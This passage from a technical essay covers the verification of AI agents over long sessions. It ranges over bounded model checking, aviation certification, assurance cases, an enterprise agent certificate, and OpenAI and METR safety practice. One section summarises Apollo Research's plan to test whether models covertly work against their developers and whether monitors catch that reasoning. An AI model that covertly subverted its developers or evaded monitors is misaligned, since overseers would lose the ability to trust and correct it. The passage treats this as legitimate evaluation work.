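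They also report that a simulation once revealed a condition they had overlooked, so they had to redo the depth analysis. They say the method has led to working chips on many designs, but they don't report how many bugs escaped it. The evidence that their depths are sufficient is therefore mostly their own experience.

An agent's harness may suit this approach because engineers can read its code and list what fills up, expires or repeats, such as the context, the log buffer, access tokens and scheduled jobs. Nobody can make a similar list for the language model. If some arrangement of 400 earlier messages makes the model ignore a rule, engineers have no queue or counter from which to derive the number 400.

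### From deep searches to certificates

The Hardware Model Checking Competition compares verification tools on a shared set of problems. Froleyks and colleagues describe how its treatment of incomplete results has changed. From 2012 to 2015 and again in 2017, the competition had a separate track for deep bounded searches, to reflect how industry used the tools. In 2024 the organisers brought back a track for circuits described bit by bit and required every tool to support its answers with certificates.

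If a tool reports that a circuit is unsafe, the certificate is a trace that leads to the violation, and a simulator can replay it. If the tool reports that a circuit is safe, the certificate is a second circuit, called a *witness circuit*, with a property that may be stronger than the original one. A separate program checks two things:

- *The two circuits correspond.* Every start and every step of the original has a counterpart in the witness, and the original property holds wherever the witness's property does.
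- *The witness's property is an inductive invariant.* It holds at the start, and every step preserves it.

A violation in the original circuit would then imply one in the witness, which the invariant rules out. The checking program doesn't have to repeat the search or rely on the search tool being correct. For the refund agent whose gate keeps its own record, the certificate could be the same model with the property "the record equals the true total, and both are at most 500".

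A search that finds no violation in 1,000 steps does not by itself provide an invariant, so it cannot support a verdict of "safe" in this format. An engineer can still certify the bounded verdict, which depends on a formula having no solution. The SAT competitions have required solvers to produce a checkable proof of such answers for almost a decade. That proof would guard only against an error in the solver's search of the first 1,000 steps.

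Certificates required fairly little extra computation. The track had 319 problems, and the winning tool, ric3, gave answers for 248. Checking all of its certificates added 34 per cent to its total running time. For the other eight tools, the increase ranged from 2 to 66 per cent. The witness circuits were on average 1.74 times as large as the originals. Froleyks and colleagues also found that ric3 did better than abc, the previous leading tool, which does not produce certificates, even when they included ric3's checking time.

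The certificate requirement doesn't seem to have discouraged entrants, whose number rose from three at the previous competition to nine. Participants reported that writing a correct model checker took much more work than adding certificates. But the certificate format does not cover liveness, and ric3 did not solve 71 problems within the one-hour limit. Where no tool finds a proof, a bounded result may still be the best evidence available.

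### What aircraft certification requires

Published aviation guidance covers when a proof may replace a test. The main document for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011, and its supplement on formal methods is DO-333. Rushby explains in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* that complying with the earlier version, DO-178B, was the main way to get software approved, although developers could propose another.

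DO-333 accepts only sound analysis. AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, quotes the definition on its page *Relation to safety standards*: a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". A bounded checker can meet this definition if it reports that no violation occurs within 60 steps, but not if it reports that no violation ever occurs.

The wording of the requirement therefore matters. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, give the example of a requirement that a program never enter a certain error state. A clean check of the first 60 steps establishes this only if the program always finishes within 60 steps or if 60 is a completeness threshold.

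DO-178C normally requires engineers to measure which parts of the code their tests have executed. This makes little sense for a proof, which does not execute the code, so DO-333 provides four other activities for software verified only by proof. Moy and Ledinot describe them:

- Engineers show that they have fully verified each requirement and have justified every assumption behind the proof.
- They show that the requirements specify the correct output for every possible input.
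- They check that data in the code flows only where the design intended.
- They look for code that does not correspond to any requirement, using a manual review or another method that is not formal.

The duty to justify assumptions applies naturally to proof depth. An engineer who proves that the refund agent is safe for 60 steps assumes that no session runs longer. A step limit in the harness could justify this assumption if each session begins in the checked starting state, but a statement that most sessions end before step 60 could not.

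According to AbsInt, engineers who use any testing to verify a component's detailed requirements must carry out the usual test-coverage analysis for the whole component, even if they also use proofs. A team that adds a few tests to fill the gap left by a bounded proof therefore cannot limit its coverage analysis to that gap.

NASA summarises DO-333 as allowing formal methods to replace some but not all testing. AbsInt notes, for example, that engineers still need tests for temporary hardware faults and incorrect handling of interrupts. If they analyse the source code, they also have to show that the compiled program preserves the properties they proved.

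### Proofs that have replaced tests

Airbus replaced some tests with proofs on the A400M military aircraft and on the A380 and A350 airliners. Moy and Ledinot call the method *unit proof* because it replaces the testing of individual functions. Engineers write each function in C and give it a contract, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition. A theorem prover then tries to prove that the function meets its contract for every permitted input.

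Airbus began using unit proof under DO-178B, which did not provide for it, so the company had to get the certification authorities to accept it as an alternative method. Airbus still uses tests to check how the functions work together. Even with the additional checks on the compiled program, unit proof took less effort than unit testing, mainly because engineers could easily repeat the proofs when the software changed.

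Dassault Aviation experimented with proofs about flight-control software for its Falcon business jets. Engineers had previously argued by hand that abnormal inputs could not violate several hundred conditions in the software. *Abstract interpretation*, which calculates ranges wide enough to contain every value a variable can take, proved about 85 per cent of the conditions. Theorem provers dealt with the rest.

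Both companies proved properties of individual functions or of the ranges that values can take, rather than relying on a bounded search. This avoided much of the problem of long runs, because a function that meets its contract for every permitted input does so on its millionth call as well as its first. But if the function uses stored data from earlier calls, its precondition has to cover every state those calls can leave the data in. An agent's notes and summaries make such a precondition much harder to write.

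Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, which NASA commissioned in 2012, gives developers and certifiers worked examples of the guidance. It applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system, and focuses on the evidence each method can contribute towards DO-178C's requirements. The report is an illustration rather than a complete certification, so it does not establish that an authority would accept a proof limited to a certain depth.

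### Trust in the verification tool

Certifiers also need a reason to trust the program that produced the proof. Another document, DO-330, sets out how to *qualify* a tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its purpose. NASA notes that formal verification tools had rarely gone through this process, so between 2014 and 2016 it funded a simulated qualification of Kind 2, a model checker that uses k-induction. The simulation did not approve the tool for a real aircraft.

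In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) studied an alternative similar to the competition's certificates. The model checker produces a certificate for each proof, and a separate program checks the certificate. Developers might then qualify only the checking program, which can be much simpler than the model checker.

MathWorks (2024) sells a qualification kit for Simulink Design Verifier, a tool that looks for errors in graphical models of control systems. According to the company, the kit contains the evidence of soundness that DO-333 requires. Such evidence makes the tool's results more trustworthy, but a result checked for a limited number of steps still covers only those steps.

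AbsInt also covers IEC 61508, a standard for industrial systems, and EN 50128, a standard for railway software. AbsInt describes a general duty to identify hazards and show that the software does not violate its safety goals. Depending on how critical the software is, developers may have to use formal methods or tests with sufficient coverage. This duty does not determine how much weight to give a proof that stops at a fixed depth.

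### Incomplete proofs in an assurance case

A bounded proof that cannot replace tests can still serve as evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument can include several kinds of evidence, with an explanation of each one's limits.

Denney and Pai, in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, point out that many assurance cases cite only the result of a formal tool. A reader learns that the tool reported success, but not the tool's assumptions or whether the result supports the claim. They call this gap in confidence an *assurance deficit*.

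They address this by including the tool's reasoning in the argument. They demonstrate this on the autopilot of an unmanned aircraft, where one claim is that the software correctly calculates a control value for the ailerons during descent. Their system translates the claim into a formal statement, divides it into smaller conditions, and links each condition to its proof and the assumptions behind it. An assessor can follow the argument from the original claim to the individual proofs and look for weak points.

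*On Using Results of Code-level Bounded Model Checking in Assurance* (Cârlan, Ratiu and Schätz, 2016) applies a similar idea to bounded proofs of C programs. These proofs are often incomplete because engineers restrict the program's environment to make the search manageable.

Cârlan and colleagues propose a reusable pattern for the argument. The engineer describes what makes the proof incomplete, treats each omission as an assurance deficit, and adds tests to reduce it. They tried the pattern on three safety-critical software components, using the model checker CBMC and the development environment mbeddr. They describe this experience as preliminary, and certifiers have not adopted the pattern as a rule.

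Suppose a bounded check of the shop's function for adding up a batch of refunds finds no error in batches of up to 20, but larger batches are possible. The assurance case would state that the proof does not cover these, and the engineer would test some of them. If the function stores the number of refunds in eight bits, the count returns to 0 at 256. Tests with 21 and 100 refunds would miss this fault, but a test with 300 could find it. The engineer therefore has to choose tests based on what might go wrong outside the proof, and no finite set of tests covers every larger batch.

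The choice matters just as much for the refund agent. Its proof covers 60 steps, and random tests that run for 61, like those in the earlier example, would almost certainly miss the violation. If the tests run for 120 steps, the requests add up to 600 on average. Compaction at step 60 lets almost all of them through, so about 99.8 per cent of the tests exceed the limit of 500. Stating the bound in the assurance case therefore helps only if the tester runs tests far enough past it.

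### Systems that change while they run

Rushby's proposal concerns *adaptive* systems, which change their behaviour during use, for example to keep a damaged aircraft under control. Developers cannot fully specify this behaviour in advance. DO-178B expected a complete specification, so Rushby found no clear way for adaptive systems to comply with it. An AI agent that works from its own notes creates a similar difficulty.

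Rushby suggests an assurance case in which software checks as much of the argument as possible. The engineer describes the system abstractly, then states a claim and the assumptions it depends on. A solver uses bounded model checking to look for a counterexample and k-induction to try to prove the claim. The proof cannot succeed if the engineer has forgotten a necessary assumption, so people can concentrate on whether the stated assumptions are believable. Rushby demonstrates the approach on a pair of computers that check each other, a simplified example loosely based on the fuel system of an Airbus A340.

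Even a successful proof depends on its assumptions, so Rushby also proposes monitoring them while the system runs. A monitor could switch the aircraft to its adaptive controls when an assumption fails.

The switch can itself create a danger. In 1997, an automatic safeguard on American Airlines Flight 903 reset part of the aircraft's electronics because it treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible. The reading was correct, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to regain control. Stopping an agent at its checked horizon can also cause harm, for example if it has converted only half of a company's database. The assurance case therefore has to show that the agent behaves safely up to step 60 and can stop safely there.

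## What assessors of AI agents accept

Assessors of AI agents do not yet have settled rules like those for aircraft software. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) point out this gap for agents that companies use in regulated industries. Developers, vendors and outside evaluators must therefore decide for themselves how much evidence is enough, including how long a test should run.

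An assessor who relies on short tests should state how long the tested sessions were, limit the approval to that length, and require new tests before the agent runs for longer. For the refund agent, this means writing "60 steps" on the approval and repeating the check before the shop permits a 61st step.

The *safety case* is a natural place to state the session length. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". That context includes the length of a session and the notes and files that an agent brings from earlier sessions. If the safety case leaves them out, a reader can't tell whether a clean record over 60 steps is evidence that a session of 5,000 steps would be safe.

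### A certificate for enterprise agents

Tuan and Sanyal propose a *Trust Certificate* that a company would need before deploying an agent. They designed it for FAOS, an agent platform developed by the company Tuan founded.

The certificate begins with an *operational envelope*, which lists the agent's permitted actions, its subject areas, the safety properties it must satisfy, the regulations that apply, and how much it may do without human approval. For example, an agent that checks for money laundering may file reports and escalate cases but may not approve loans, and it must never tell customers that the bank has reported them.

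A program then generates test scenarios from an *ontology*, a structured description of an industry's terms and rules. The agent responds to each scenario, and a language model judges the response. The agent is approved if it passes at least 95 per cent of the scenarios. Between 80 and 95 per cent, a person has to decide, and below 80 per cent the platform blocks the agent.

The certificate has six components: the envelope, the scenarios, the results, the verdict, the date and a digital signature. It has no field for the length of the tested sessions. The envelope's safety properties must hold "across all agent executions", so the claim covers sessions of any length. But the proposed test runner stops each scenario after 60 seconds by default. An agent that takes ten seconds per step would complete six steps in that time.

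Agents with more autonomy must be tested on more scenarios and reach a higher pass mark, but the scenarios don't have to be longer. The most autonomous agents report to a person only after they have finished, so they will probably run the longest.

The pass mark is also hard to apply to a long session. If an agent failed in 5 per cent of minutes of ordinary work, the rate allowed under the certificate, it would complete an hour without failing only 4.6 per cent of the time. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the scenarios are a deliberate mix of routine and hostile cases rather than a sample of ordinary work.

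A certificate expires after a set period, and it becomes invalid at once if the agent's code, its model version or the ontology changes. Sessions can get longer without any of these changing. If the step limit is a setting stored outside the code, the shop can raise it from 60 to 5,000 and keep the certificate. The agent's memory can also grow for months under the same certificate. This gap would close if the envelope included the step limit and the permitted starting state, and the signature covered both.

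Tuan and Sanyal's pilot study measured how well the scenarios cover the regulations, not how agents behave late in a session. Scenarios generated from ontologies covered 48.3 per cent of a 125-requirement checklist, and scenarios built around invented users covered 33.1 per cent. The proposed certificate requires 95 per cent coverage. No agent in the pilot reached the pass mark for approval. The thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has yet compared them with failure rates in use.

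They also planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions, such as a wrong threshold or a missing rule. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the generator, the ontology-based scenarios caught 40 per cent of them. All of the faults were present from the first step, so short scenarios had a fair chance of finding them. Tuan and Sanyal report another fault of this kind from a Vietnamese bank, where a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names and the agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A test with one well-chosen name can reveal that fault. Six-step scenarios would miss any fault that first appears after a compaction at step 60.

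### The bounded and probabilistic definitions

Tuan and Sanyal also define stronger checks that could one day support a certificate. The first is bounded model checking of an agent *A* for a property φ:

BMC(A, φ, k) ⇔ every trace of A with at most k steps satisfies φ

It is meant for agents whose sessions always end within *k* steps, such as those that answer a single request. For any other agent, it gives an ordinary bounded verdict.

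The second definition allows for the randomness of language models:

PBMC(A, φ, k, δ) ⇔ P(a trace satisfies φ, given that it has at most k steps) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose *k* is 60 and δ is 0.01. The agent meets the definition if a trace of up to 60 steps satisfies the property with a probability of at least 99 per cent, so up to one run in a hundred may break the rule. Tuan and Sanyal describe this as a guarantee "with confidence 1−δ" across all traces of that length, which a buyer could easily misread as 99 per cent confidence that no run will break the rule. An assessor who estimates the probability from tests needs a separate confidence level for that estimate.

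The condition "given that it has at most *k* steps" is ambiguous too. With *k* = 60, it could refer to the first 60 steps of every session, or only to sessions that finish within 60 steps. Suppose 90 per cent of sessions finish by step 60 and 0.5 per cent of these break a rule, while 30 per cent of the longer sessions do. The agent meets the definition on the second reading, although 3.45 per cent of all its sessions break the rule.

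Tuan and Sanyal suggest calculating such probabilities with tools such as PRISM, a model checker for systems whose steps have known probabilities. However, they also observe that language-model agents lack the well-defined transition rules that model checking normally assumes. Without those rules, an assessor can only estimate the probabilities by running the agent.

### A report that the agent must eventually file

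One of their example properties comes from American rules against money laundering. Whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000, the agent must eventually file a currency transaction report:

□(amount > 10000 ⇒ ◇ file_ctr)

Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Tuan and Sanyal call this a safety property, but by the usual definition it is a liveness property. Checking up to a fixed bound can neither refute nor prove it for an agent that keeps running, because a missing report could still come after the search stops, and an agent that has filed every report so far could fail to file the next.

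An assessor can get a definite answer by counting a report still missing at the end of a trace as a violation. Dantas and colleagues use such finite-trace rules for an agent's plans, which always have a last action. But Tuan and Sanyal's bounded definition covers every trace of up to *k* steps, including one that stops just as the large transaction arrives. On that trace, an agent violates the property even if it files its report on the next step.

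The table compares this punctual agent with one that never files, using a bound of 60 steps and a large transaction at step 30:

| What the assessor counts as a violation | Agent that files on the next step | Agent that never files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a report that can never come | Undecided | Undecided |
| A missing report at the end of any trace | Fails | Fails |
| A missing report at the end of a complete session | Passes | Fails |
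| No report within 20 steps of the transaction | Passes | Fails |

The first two rules don't distinguish between the agents. Counting only complete sessions works if every session ends within 60 steps. The 20-step deadline also works for an agent that keeps running, except for transactions after step 40. A search for loops could expose the second agent as well, but only if the engineer left FAOS's ever-growing log of actions out of the model.

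Banks usually count filing deadlines in days rather than steps. If a bank has 15 days to file, a 60-second scenario can test the deadline only by simulating the passage of time. The agent's session may also end before the deadline, so the test has to cover the later session that takes over the job.

Tuan and Sanyal's design also includes a monitor that re-evaluates each property after every event while the agent is in use. If the agent violates a property, the monitor pauses the agent, undoes the action or alerts a person. If the result is inconclusive, the monitor adds one to a counter called a watchdog. A strict evaluation of the reporting rule is inconclusive after every event, so the counter rises just as fast for the punctual agent as for the one that never files. Tuan and Sanyal do not specify what count should trigger a response. A counter that started at each large transaction and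 stopped when the agent filed the report would be more useful, in effect replacing "eventually" with a deadline.

### METR's time horizon is not a session length

The time horizons that METR publishes are measured in hours of a person's working time, and they are not a limit on how long an agent can run. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might need only one hour and 100 steps for a task that takes a person two working days. Another agent might take 5,000 steps to work through a queue of small jobs that would each take a person ten minutes or less.

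The horizon is not a safety limit either, because by definition the agent fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. A successful attempt can also include a forbidden action if the scoring considers only the finished work.

METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, since only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If an agent attempted each once and solved three, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would run from 15 to 95 per cent. The 16-hour ceiling therefore reflects a shortage of long tasks, and agents may be able to do harder work than METR can measure. However, the figure does not justify leaving an agent running for 16 hours.

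### How OpenAI treats long runs

In its July 2026 post on long-horizon models, OpenAI writes that an evaluation should reflect the "horizon length" of runs in real use, a principle that the enterprise certificate lacks. OpenAI adopted this view after its earlier evaluations missed failures in a model that worked for long periods.

Evaluations that match the typical session length can miss the sessions in which an agent takes most of its steps. If 95 per cent of sessions last 100 steps and 5 per cent last 5,000, evaluations of 100 steps match nearly all the sessions, but the long ones contain 72 per cent of the steps. This is presumably why OpenAI refers to the distribution of runs as well as their length.

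The post doesn't give the length of OpenAI's new evaluations or a maximum length for the sessions it allowed afterwards, so outsiders cannot check whether the two match. OpenAI says it still has to work on testing over longer runs, and it does not claim that tests alone are enough.

OpenAI had identified long runs as a possible source of severe harm more than a year earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made "Long-range Autonomy" a research category, so the company would study the risk and develop tests for it. The framework's binding thresholds applied only to tracked categories, such as cybersecurity, where a model that reached a high level needed safeguards before release. This may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

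OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argue that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

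*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes how the review would work. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company also prepares a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

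A training run of this kind consists of many separate attempts at tasks rather than one session, so a decision to let training continue for another month does not determine how long any one attempt may last. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. Neither article reports a rule about session length. The plan to pause could still apply if researchers found that a model behaved worse in attempts longer than those the safety case had considered, but someone would first have to test attempts of that length.

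### Claims for outside assessors to test

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces parts of Apollo's plan. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. They will assess four claims:

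- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

None of the four claims specifies a session length, which matters more for some than for others. The claim about internal use covers any session OpenAI's employees have run, including very long ones, provided the records are complete and someone recognises an attempt, but it cannot cover sessions longer than those. The claim about evaluations depends on how long the evaluators let the model work. If they stop after an hour, they have no evidence about whether the model would first attempt subversion on the second day.

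The claim about detection is harder to assess from ordinary use, because there may be few or no attempts for the monitor to detect. Apollo could test the claim by placing artificial attempts early and late in long sessions and comparing how often the monitor catches them.

Apollo plans to publish its methods, its limitations and any questions it could not assess, so its reports could include the lengths of the runs it examined. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

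### When longer sessions call for a new assessment

Developers usually tie assessments to stages in a model's development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says evaluations typically take place during training and before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside users. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

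A session can get much longer without the agent moving to a new stage. An employee might let an internal agent work for a week instead of an hour, for example, without giving it any new tools. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools. This monitoring lasts as long as the session, so it can catch failures that the stage review missed, but only if the monitor can still detect them late in the session.

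Other duties arise on a schedule or when the system changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to California's law on frontier AI and to the European Union's rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the European rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. A memory store that lets an agent keep working for weeks might count as one. Raising a step limit from 60 to 5,000 would less clearly count, since the model and its tools stay the same.

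Tuan and Sanyal designed their certificate with several laws in mind, including the EU AI Act and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. They report that the Vietnamese law took effect in March 2026, classes AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, and gives banks and insurers until September 2027 to comply. They criticize existing laws and guidance for specifying what to verify but not how. If they are right, an assessor working under these rules still has to choose and justify the length of the tests.

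Engineers can automate some of the retesting. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe how assurance cases often cite outdated results because nobody repeats the verification after engineers change the system. Their method links each claim to a formal requirement and a model of the software. When the model changes, the tools repeat the proofs and put the new results into the assurance case. One of their examples is a robot that removes screws and adapts when it encounters a new type of screw.

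The refund shop could do the same by including the step limit in its model of the harness. If someone raised the limit from 60 to 61 steps, the tools would repeat the bounded check, find the overpayment and withdraw the approval. If the rule itself changed, for example to set a new refund limit, a person would still have to restate it. The formal model does not cover how the language model behaves in longer sessions, so the shop would have to arrange new tests of that separately.
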